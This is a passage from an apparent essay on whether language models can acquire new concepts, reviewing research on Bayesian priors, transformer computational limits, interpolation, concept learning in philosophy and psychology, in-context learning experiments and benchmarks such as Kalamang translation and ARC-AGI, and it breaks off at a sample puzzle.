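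Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained a small transformer to tell two types of rule apart. Some sequences followed an arbitrary code on 16 numbers. Others followed a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round at 16. As long as each symbol always stood for the same number, the transformer did almost as well as the exact calculation. Then the researchers reassigned the symbols in every sequence and supplied a key at the start. The transformer's error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network with 112 times as many weights did little better, at 1.17 bits.

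The network had the concepts it needed, although its failure looks like the kind of fixed limit that Misra describes. Rotations were in the training data and the key was in the context. A network trained only to read the key got every answer right, so the ability that training failed to produce was reading the key and then doing arithmetic with the result. When the rule swapped symbols in pairs, so that 3 gives 9 and 9 gives 3, the network needed no arithmetic, and reassigning the symbols did no harm. Dalal and colleagues also found that their networks never learned to detect rules of the form ax + b, and they leave open whether other training methods would help.

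The most direct support for Misra comes from another group, Feder and Urbanke. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested transformers on data from outside the family they had trained on. Each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, as a square on a chessboard stands for a column and a row. In training, the next column depended only on the current column, and the next row only on the current row. For the test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the squares, so the columns and rows the network had learned to read from them were meaningless.

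They worked out in advance how an ideal Bayesian predictor would perform with a fixed assumption that columns and rows move independently. In one setting, its loss would stay about 2.24 bits per symbol above that of a predictor using the true probabilities, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.31 bits above the same baseline. Given enough data, ignoring columns and rows and counting which symbol follows which would have worked better, but the transformer had not learned to use that method.

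In another experiment, with 16 symbols, Feder and Urbanke reassigned the labels in every *training* sequence. Transformers with eight layers then learned to work out from each new sequence which symbols belonged together, and they came within 0.003 bits of the ideal. Whether a shuffled board falls within a transformer's space of concepts therefore depends largely on what it trained on. Language models train on far more varied material than the transformers in these experiments. They may well have limits of this kind, but these experiments don't show where those limits are.

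### Impossible and merely improbable hypotheses

The transformer that could not cope with the shuffled board illustrates a simple fact about Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the data D arrive, and P(H | D) is its probability afterwards. If the prior is zero, P(H | D) is also zero whatever the data are, so a learner that gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero will never reach it by updating.

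Whether a fixed space matters depends on what it leaves out, and it can leave out very little. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a prior that covers every computer program. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs get more weight, but no program gets zero. This space is fixed, but it contains every theory that a computer can simulate, including relativity. The remaining limits are a theory's prior weight, which may be extremely low, and the time needed to find it. There are about 10^30 programs with 100 bits, and a computer that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

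Language models also rule out very little. Their last step turns scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as attention, and an exponential is never zero. Rounding aside, a model trained on physics from before 1905 gives some probability to every text that its tokens can spell, including Einstein's papers. That is no more impressive than printing every string of letters. But Misra's imaginary model has unlimited computing power, and with unlimited attempts "never" is too strong. It makes more sense to ask whether the probability is high enough for a feasible search to find the theory, and whether the model could distinguish it from wrong ones.

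Any learner needs more evidence to favor a hypothesis that starts with a low prior. Suppose a hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down than its rival, so that its prior odds are 1 to 2^20, or about one in a million, and suppose each observation is four times as likely under the hypothesis as under its rival. After n observations the odds are 4^n / 2^20.

| Observations | Odds on the hypothesis |
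|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 1 to 262,144 |
| 5 | 1 to 1,024 |
| 10 | even |
| 15 | 1,024 to 1 |

This calculation is the same for a person, a crow or a transformer. To reach even odds after one such observation, the learner has to start at odds of one to four. The only alternative is a much stronger observation, one that the right hypothesis makes about a million times as likely. So anyone who solves a one-shot novel problem from a weak clue must have given the answer a substantial prior. People get their priors from evolution, upbringing and schooling, and models get theirs from training. Critics therefore need to show that no feasible training produces priors that suit new situations as well as ours do. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the space of concepts being fixed.

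Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They start from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's theory of why models make false statements, which assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Because falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, any learning algorithm would then have almost no chance of making a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues assume instead that the training data make some unseen statements more plausible than others. On this theory, a model that makes discoveries must also make errors at a corresponding rate. If each of the more plausible statements has a one in ten chance of being true, a model that proposes them can expect nine errors for every discovery.

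Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects, then counted how many proposals exactly matched answers from after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, as the theory predicts. The results show that a model can go beyond its data without a new space of concepts. They don't show that it can reach a new concept, because the answers were new but the type of question was familiar.

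For a learner with limited time, an idea can be new even if it follows from what the learner already knows, because working it out may take a billion steps. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and its play gave grandmasters new ideas. This is a difficult case for the objection that computation can't add anything to what a learner already has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses theorems that seem to support the objection, since they imply that processing data by a fixed rule can't increase the total information. According to the paper, though, whatever AlphaZero added is not information in the sense of these theorems.

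### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A model must also be able to work out what a hypothesis implies, and its architecture limits how much computation it can do before it produces a token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive steps, however long the input is. Suppose someone puts five cups in a row and swaps pairs of them thousands of times. A person can keep track by updating the order after each swap, so she takes more steps when there are more swaps. A transformer that must name the final order immediately can't add steps in this way.

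William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They proved that if the precision of a transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, then every problem the transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC0. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are on. TC0 includes multiplying two long numbers, but most theorists believe, though nobody has proved it, that it doesn't include tracking five cups through any number of swaps.

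Written intermediate steps extend what a transformer can do. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that write tokens and read them back before answering. If the number of written tokens can grow in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track the cups by writing down their order after each swap. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers with small changes to the standard design can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which include most of what people use computers for.

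The theorem is about weights that a transformer could have, which training may not find. Real contexts also have limited length. Still, the result removes one possible reason for the architectural claim. A proof that a transformer can't do something in one pass applies only to answers given without intermediate steps, and developers now train models to reason at length in writing before they answer hard questions. The same caveat applies to the failures in the wind tunnels, because those networks had to answer without writing anything down.

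### Do models only interpolate?

Sceptics often express the idea of a fixed space by saying that models can only interpolate. With a single quantity, such as temperature, this means staying between the lowest and highest values in the data. With many quantities at once, a common definition uses the convex hull, which is the smallest convex region that contains all the data. In two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A point x is in the hull of the data points x_1, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

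x = w_1 x_1 + … + w_N x_N, where every w_i ≥ 0 and w_1 + … + w_N = 1

By this definition, models hardly ever interpolate. A point in the hull has to lie within the range of the data on every coordinate. With 1,000 random data points, a new point has a 99.8% chance of falling within the range on any one coordinate. The chance of falling within the range on every coordinate is only about 14% with 1,000 independent coordinates, and about two in a billion with 10,000. The chance of landing in the hull is even lower, because the hull leaves out the corners of the box formed by these ranges.

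*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, argues that in high dimensions new data almost always fall outside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. For large d, a new point is likely to be in the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, which is about 11 trillion for d = 100. The paper also found that new points usually fall outside the hull in standard image collections, which networks still classify well, and in the internal vectors of trained networks. LeCun evidently can't base his doubts about language models on new inputs falling outside the hull, since networks can handle such inputs.

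Attention computes weighted averages, so each average lies within the convex hull of the values it combines. But those values come from the current context, not the training data, and later steps in the network can move the result outside that hull.

None of this shows that models extrapolate well in any interesting sense. A photograph of a cat can be outside the hull because of a few unusual pixels, so the hull doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. It is better to ask, as Millière and Buckner's careful sceptic does, how much support the training examples give, but to test this, researchers need a measure of similarity that suits the task.

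Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, nevertheless use the hull to define a limit on language models. They place a task beyond this horizon if it requires extrapolation outside the hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't contain, or information from after its training. They had a language model write programs to fabricate measurements from a circuit with diodes, and compared the results with real measurements. The fabricated values for voltage, current and resistance agreed too closely, to within about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, whereas the real readings were off by about 0.006 ohms. When the model also received the full experimental procedure, all of its data fell in the wrong voltage range.

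Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the limit is inherent in the architecture, which goes far beyond their evidence. Nearly everything new lies outside the hull, including much that models do well, so being outside it can't explain why this task went badly. They describe the physics of their circuit as underrepresented in training text, which implies that some training text covers it. Any reasoner is limited by not having later information. An engineer who invented the readings would probably get the noise wrong too, and a discrepancy of 10^−17 is typical of a script that calculates resistance from voltage and current. The wrong voltage range is a real mistake, but bad data for one circuit can't show what every language model must get wrong.

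### Can anyone learn a new concept?

People may also be limited to a fixed space of concepts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept that they couldn't already express. He assumed that learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them. Suppose a psychologist shows a learner coloured shapes and tells her which ones are "blicks". The learner eventually confirms that something is a blick if and only if it is green and square. She could test this hypothesis only because she could already think "green and square", so she has learned which of her existing concepts the word stands for.

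Fodor argued that to learn any concept C, a learner has to confirm a hypothesis of the form "x is C if and only if x is F", where F means the same as C. She can form that hypothesis only if she can already think F, in which case she already has the concept. Fodor inferred that all concepts not composed of simpler ones are innate, and he believed that few everyday concepts are composed that way. This seemed to make even the concept "carburettor" innate. He later put more weight on the possibility that experience gives people concepts through some causal process other than learning.

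Fodor's argument doesn't rely on any facts about computers, so critics can't use it against language models alone. If it is sound, people also don't learn new concepts, so either they aren't generally intelligent or general intelligence doesn't require learning new concepts. A critic could reply that living bodies acquire concepts through the causal process Fodor had in mind. But training also changes a network causally, so the critic would have to explain why only the changes in bodies can produce new concepts.

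The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's account of learning. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is how children learn to count. Infants can keep track of up to three or four objects, and they have a rough sense of larger amounts, so they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 9. In Carey's view, neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Two-year-olds learn to recite "one, two, three, four" like a nursery rhyme. For months they understand only "one", and if someone asks for three toys they grab a handful. They then learn "two", and later "three". At around three and a half or four, they realise that each word in the list means one more than the word before, and from then on they can count out seven toys.

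Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The child first learns a set of symbols and their order, and only later learns what they mean. She argues that the resulting concepts can express things that the child's earlier abilities could not. Critics, including Fodor, objected that the child's final insight is itself a hypothesis, so the child must already be able to think "one more" to arrive at it.

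Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of this process in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012). At first, their simulated learner can check whether a set has one, two or three members, remove a member, find the next word in a memorised list, and use a definition within itself. It combines these operations into programs that assign number words to sets, with a prior that favours short programs and disfavours self-reference. It learns from number words paired with sets of objects, and small numbers are the most common, as in speech to children.

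The learner works out "one" first, then "two" and then "three". With more data, it switches to a single program for the whole list of number words. If a set has one member, the program returns "one". Otherwise, it removes a member, finds the word for the remaining set, and returns the next word in the list. The program also covers numbers the learner has seen few or no examples of.

Fodor is right that the starting operations made this program possible, but the learner couldn't count until it had constructed the program. The learner can build and use more concepts over time, although the range it can express in principle never changes. "A fixed stock of concepts" could refer to either. If it refers to what a system can express in principle, the stock can be fixed and still include concepts that nobody has thought of yet. If it refers to what training has already built, critics have to show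 that a model builds nothing further during use, and whether it does depends partly on how its representations change within a prompt.

### Exploring a space and transforming it

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a distinction much like Misra's. Besides combining familiar ideas, people can explore a conceptual space, as a composer does when writing another piece in an established style. They can also transform the space by changing its rules, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he abandoned the home key around which Western composers had organised their music. August Kekulé did it when he proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists thought in terms of open chains. In Boden's terms, Misra claims that language models combine ideas and explore conceptual spaces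 but never transform those spaces.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins put Boden's theory into mathematical form in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). He starts with a universe of all possible concepts. A set of rules, R, picks out the conceptual space, for example all pieces of tonal music. A strategy, T, determines how the creator moves from one idea to the next, and a set of standards, E, determines which ideas are valuable. Exploratory creativity means searching with a given R and T, and transformational creativity means replacing either one. But the possible replacements also form a space, which the creator again searches with a strategy and standards, so transformational creativity is exploratory creativity in the space of possible rules and strategies.

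Misra's contrast between navigating a space and creating one is less sharp if Wiggins is right. A model that lists the assumptions of a theory, denies one of them and works out the consequences is already searching at the higher level, even though its weights stay the same. Absolute time can be denied in one sentence, but it was much harder to identify it as the assumption to give up and to find what should replace it. If a theory has 30 assumptions, there are 30 ways to drop one, 435 ways to drop two, and no limit to the possible replacements. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, similarly separates an agent's skill with its current set of concepts from its ability to move to another, and treats both as matters of degree.

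Wiggins's result doesn't show that language models are any good at this. His universe contains every concept by definition, and a search through possible rules needs standards for judging which rules are better. A model trained on Newtonian physics might easily write down a theory without absolute time and then reject it as absurd. This is a serious worry, but a new theory can do better by old standards. Einstein gave up absolute time because he wanted to keep two older ideas. One was the principle, which goes back to Galileo, that the laws of motion are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed. The other was the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations.

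## What can a model learn from its prompt when its weights do not change?

Step 3 of the argument from fixed concepts is that a model gains no new concepts after training. Yet language models appear to learn while people use them. Given the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model will continue with "dog" without being told to translate. This example is weak evidence of learning, because the model was trained on plenty of French and may have recognised a task it already knew. To find out whether a model can learn something new from a prompt, researchers need to control everything it was trained on.

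### Inferring an unfamiliar function

Suppose a café doesn't display its prices. One customer pays 8 for two coffees and a cake, and another pays 9 for one coffee and three cakes. The only prices that fit both bills are 3 for a coffee and 2 for a cake, so four coffees and two cakes will cost 16.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer on numbers alone, without any text, to solve problems like this with 20 items on the menu. Each price list was a list w of 20 random numbers, each order was another such list x, and the bill was w_1x_1 + … + w_20x_20. A prompt contained a series of orders with their bills, then a final order whose bill the transformer had to predict. Each of the 32 million training prompts used a new price list. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the transformer on price lists that were not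 in its training data.

With 20 bills, ordinary algebra recovers the prices exactly. The transformer's average error was 0.02 after 20 bills and 0.0006 after 40, where always answering zero would give an error of about 1. It can't have done this by reusing a price list memorized in training, because even the best match among the 32 million training lists would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer did about as well when trained on only 10,000 different lists, where the best match would have given an error of about 0.5. Its weights must therefore contain a method for working out prices. The method also worked fairly well under some changes that were absent from training, such as random errors in the bills.

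This refutes the simplest version of step 3. The frozen transformer can use a price list that was never in its training data, but only because of the activations it computes from the bills in its prompt. A critic can reply that the transformer was trained only on price lists. In Gärdenfors's terms, working out a new price list is like learning "teal" rather than separating mass from weight.

### How a network uses examples

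Large language models do some of their in-context learning by copying. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of head that work together. Suppose a story introduces a character called Blorvik Tamsen. A previous-token head adds information about each token's predecessor to that token's vector, so the vector at "Tamsen" records that "Blorvik" came before it. When "Blorvik" appears again, an induction head gives a high relevance score to the position that followed "Blorvik" last time, which makes "Tamsen" a likely continuation. (Real names often take several tokens, but the principle is the same.) This copying works for names that never occurred in training because it doesn't depend on what the names are.

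Copying can't explain how a model completes "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →", an example from *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), because the answer, "Tokyo", doesn't appear in the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, handles five tasks given by examples. The lower layers build a representation of each example, drawing partly on the examples before it, and the higher layers combine these representations to identify the task. In the capitals example, the model can get the relation from the prompt, but the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan has to come from the weights. A critic could fairly call this retrieval, but it is harder to say the same about the price lists, since there was no stored list to retrieve.

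### Context as a temporary change of weights

Step 3 assumes that a model with fixed weights must always treat its inputs the same way. Dherin, Munn and colleagues showed in *Learning without training* (2025) that adding context to a prompt has the same effect as changing the weights and leaving the context out.

In a transformer, the output of attention goes to an ordinary neural network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the attention output at some token when the context is missing, and let Δa be the shift that the context causes. With the context, the layer computes W(a + Δa), which equals Wa + WΔa. Without the context, a layer with weights W + M would compute Wa + Ma. The two results are the same if Ma = WΔa. Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the one with the smallest entries overall (the smallest sum of squares) is

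M = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying M by a gives WΔa, as required, because aᵀa = ‖a‖².

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and Δa = (0, 1).

1. With the context, the input to the layer is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and W leaves it at (1, 1).
2. To get the same result without the context, we calculate M. WΔa is (0, 1), and ‖a‖² is 1. Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).
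3. The changed weights W + M have rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Applied to a = (1, 0), they give (1, 1), as before.
4. Applied to (0, 1), which is at right angles to a, the changed weights still give (0, 1).

Mathematicians call M a rank-one matrix, because it responds to only one direction in its input, in this case the direction of a.

The formula requires that a is not zero, because multiplying zero by any matrix W gives zero. It also assumes that W comes straight after attention. Real transformers have extra connections that carry each vector past the attention step. For these, Dherin and colleagues derive a longer version that also changes a vector of constants in the layer. They tested it on a ten-layer transformer that had learned linear functions like the café's prices. The outputs with the context matched those with changed weights to about one part in a million.

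So a model with frozen weights can behave exactly like a model with different weights. This alone doesn't amount to learning, because the formula holds for any prompt, even gibberish, and for an untrained network with random weights. Similarly, a pocket calculator will add five to the next number once someone has typed "5 +", but it hasn't acquired a concept. The change also has to be useful. In experiments with linear functions, Dherin and colleagues found that the implied weight changes reduced the error much as real training on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. This is better evidence of learning, although it comes from simple tasks.

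The implied change also differs from real training in two ways. First, M depends on the token. If another token had a = (0, 1) and the same shift, M would have rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) instead. A single set of changed weights can therefore usually only approximate the context's effect on all tokens, though Dherin and colleagues found a good approximation for a one-layer transformer. Second, the change lasts only as long as the context. Without the context, Δa is zero, so M is zero and the effective weights are W again. A model that worked out the café's prices in one conversation has to see the bills again in the next, unless someone stores them or keeps training the model during use.

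### Familiar words on an unfamiliar map

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can change how a model represents words it already knows. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they took a random walk on the grid, moving one step up, down, left or right each time, and wrote down the words they passed. The prompt was this list of words, with no mention of the grid. The model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024.

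As the walk got longer, the model increasingly predicted words that were next to the current one on the grid. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's recent internal vectors for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In another experiment, they arranged the words in a ring. The vectors for "apple" and "orange" were still close together in the sixth layer, as the words' ordinary meanings would suggest, but by about the 26th layer they were on opposite sides, as they were in the ring.

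To measure the fit, Park and colleagues calculated the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" are in a row, in that order. If a network puts them at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If it puts them at 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy fell as the walk went on and reached its lowest point shortly before the predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the layout, then uses it to predict the next word.

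The old meanings sometimes remained. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled order on a ring, the two main directions in the vectors still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. The model learned to predict the scrambled order well anyway.

These results count against the idea that training fixes how a model relates its concepts. A list of words changed which words were close together in the model's representation space. But the model may not have needed a new kind of structure. Its training text contains many maps, tables, calendars and board games, so it could have fitted the words into a grid or ring that it could already represent. Chess960 similarly puts the pieces in unfamiliar places on the usual board.

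*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, proposes a simpler explanation of the grid, in which the model just copies earlier word pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, then "bird" must be next to "apple", so an induction head that predicts "bird" after "apple" will be right without any map. The researchers tested this by switching off some of Llama's 1,024 heads and measuring how much probability the model still gave to valid next words.

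| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.2. Removing the previous-token heads broke up the grid in the vectors, but removing the induction heads did not. The reply suggests that the grid is a by-product of heads that mix each word's vector with the previous one. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so this mixing makes neighbours' vectors more alike. When the researchers gave each word a random vector, adding the average of its neighbours' vectors once was enough to produce a clear grid.

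This is a good explanation of how the model predicts the next word, but by the reply's own account, the explanation doesn't fully account for the grid. Previous-token heads work from the start of a walk, while the grid becomes clear only after many words.

### Having a map and using it

If the grid in the vectors is only a by-product, models should have trouble using it for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family plus OLMo 2. The models reliably continued a walk when the next word came directly after it. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word at the start of their reply, after a few formatting tokens. Yet the layout was just as clear in their vectors. This fits the copying explanation, because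 an induction head has no word to match when the latest token is formatting.

In a harder test, the models read a walk, saw examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid, and then had to apply the rule to another word. They were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid and mostly did worse on the larger one. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates instead of giving a walk, some models got more than 75% right on the small grid. So the models could often learn the rule, but they couldn't reliably apply it to a map they had to work out from the walk.

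Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer. Some of these models had moderate success when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the coordinates were listed, the Gemini models made almost no mistakes. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often recognised that it was a grid of the right size, which is much easier than working out where each word belongs.

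This is some of the best evidence for the critics. Someone who has the concept of a street map can use it to give directions, find a shortcut or notice that a road is missing. A structure that only helps to continue the list it came from is at most a very weak kind of concept. But the models did much better with the same structure when the prompt stated it outright, so frozen weights don't stop them from using a new arrangement. They lacked a reliable way to get from the walk to the map. Lepori and colleagues suggest that targeted training might partly fix this, which would make it a practical problem rather than an architectural one. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

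### Outside the range of the training tasks

Critics can also accept that models learn from prompts but argue that they do so only for the kinds of task they were trained on. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) provided early evidence for this in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained a transformer of the same design as Garg and colleagues' on a mixture of straight lines and waves. Each prompt gave some points on a line or wave, and the transformer had to predict the height of another point. It quickly identified which of the two it had been given and predicted about as well as a transformer trained on that kind alone.

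Then the researchers added a line and a wave, which makes a wave that climbs a slope. The transformer's predictions were reasonable if one of the two clearly dominated. If both contributed substantially, the predictions were erratic and didn't even follow the points in the prompt. The transformer could use lines and waves separately, but it couldn't combine them. It also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range in training. The average training frequency was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

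Yadlowsky and colleagues warn that it's unclear how to apply this result to language, where nobody can say exactly what the families of tasks are or which combinations training left out. Their transformer also had only 9.5 million weights and, like the networks in the wind tunnels, had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The experiment still shows that a model that can learn two kinds of thing from a prompt can't necessarily learn their combination.

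More varied training can extend the range. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions with ten inputs. Each function is a direction in ten-dimensional space, which can be pictured as a point on a globe. The researchers took all the training functions from a cap around the North Pole and varied the cap's size in steps of 15°. A 90° cap is the northern hemisphere, and a 120° cap reaches to 30° south. They then tested each transformer on functions from the whole globe.

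With caps smaller than about 120°, the transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With larger caps, they did about equally well everywhere, although none of their training functions came from the far south. The threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers changed the number of inputs or used transformers with two or three layers instead of ten. It did depend on the kind of task:

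| Task | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|
| Linear functions | 120° |
| Linear functions with random errors in the examples | 135° |
| Sorting inputs into two classes | 135° |
| Small non-linear networks, all weights drawn from one sphere | 60° |
| Small non-linear networks, each layer's weights drawn from its own sphere | 135° |

The number of training functions also mattered. The researchers trained 480 transformers on between 4 and 2,048 different functions. With too few functions, the transformers failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many functions from a small cap, they learned a specialised method that worked only inside that cap. To learn a general method, they needed many functions from a large cap. For new functions inside the cap, the specialised method needed fewer examples in the prompt than the standard statistical method.

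A 120° cap covers three quarters of an ordinary globe and about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, so only a small region was missing from training. However, transformers trained on 45° caps, which cover less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, already generalised to some extent.

These results also show that the limit from Bayes' rule is less strict in practice. If the target function is at the South Pole, an ideal Bayesian learner with a prior of zero outside the cap can at best choose the nearest function inside it. The transformers did better because they hadn't learned the restriction exactly, so their prior was in effect wider than their training data. If the same is true of language models, we can't determine the limits of their conceptual space from a list of what they trained on.

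But the new functions were all still linear. Goddard and colleagues point out that transformers have mostly failed in studies where the type of function changed, as with the sloping wave. They also mention a study where transformers failed on linear functions at right angles to all those used in training. Training on varied tasks of one type seems to help with other tasks of that type, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to help with a different type.

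### Learning a language or a rule book from the prompt

Tests on large models are harder to interpret, because nobody knows everything that is in their training data. One solution is to use a language that is almost absent from the internet, such as Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, in western New Guinea. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new sentences. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the same test, reports 375 sentence pairs. Developers often shorten the grammar, and *SIEVE* (2026) uses a version about 50,000 tokens long.

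Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 translating into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Later in 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose prompt could hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

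A reanalysis suggests that the model learned mostly from examples rather than from the description of the language. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations of grammar from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A much simpler translation program that they trained on the translated sentences did about as well as a language model with the book.

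The models did learn from the examples, since they couldn't have got Kalamang words from anywhere else. But the result weakens the claim that a model can learn an unfamiliar system by reading an explanation of it. In the experiments on grids, by contrast, models did much better with an explicit description than with examples. The explanations of Kalamang may have helped so little because a translator has to combine many rules of grammar in a single sentence, whereas it is easy to look things up in a list of coordinates. Kalamang is also a limited test of new concepts. A sentence about a man who goes fishing needs new words and a new word order, but the model already has the concepts of men, fish and boats.

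*CL-bench* (2026) covers a wider range of material. Experts wrote documents containing knowledge that is new or very hard to find online, together with tasks that depend on it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes the test as having 1,899 tasks of four kinds: reasoning about a specialised field, applying a system of rules, carrying out a procedure, and discovering regularities in data. The material for a task averages about 10,400 tokens and can be as long as 65,000.

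When the researchers removed the documents, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so it could hardly have relied on what it remembered from training. With the documents, it solved 23.7%, the best result among the models in the original study. It clearly learned something from the prompt, but it still failed on most of the tasks.

This failure rate looks worse than it is because an answer counts as a solution only if it meets every requirement, and the tasks average almost 17 requirements each. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. Strict grading still makes sense for some tasks, such as following an unfamiliar safety procedure, where missing 8% of the steps may cause an accident.

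The results seem hard to improve by changing how a model uses the documents. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* tested twelve existing methods and found limited gains over putting all the material in the prompt. GPT-5.1 is from late 2025, though, and developers have since released much stronger models. Most of these tasks also state which rules to use. A puzzle in which the solver must find the rules is closer to the third grade of novelty.

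## How well do models solve puzzles they have not seen before?

The AI researcher François Chollet has spent years building tests in which the solver has to find the rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks. A program can become superhuman at Go after millions of practice games, or play well because its programmers built in what they knew. In either case, we learn little about how it would handle other tasks. Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less practice and prior knowledge is more intelligent.

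Leaving out some weightings, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a task's solution that the system can't take from its practice. P is the relevant knowledge it starts with, and E is the relevant information it gets from experience. At the same difficulty, a system that needs twice as much knowledge and experience gets half the score. Nobody can calculate the score for a language model, because Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general method can find. The formula is mainly a guide to designing tests.

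Chollet's standard is more lenient than step 1 of the argument from fixed concepts because he lets a solver practise, as long as the practice counts against the solver. It is also stricter because he wants the problems to be new to a system's developers as well, who could otherwise prepare the system for them.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas of objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

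Here is a simplified version of one of the public puzzles, written in numbers, as a language model would receive it. Black is 0, green is 3 and yellow is 4.

```
Example 1
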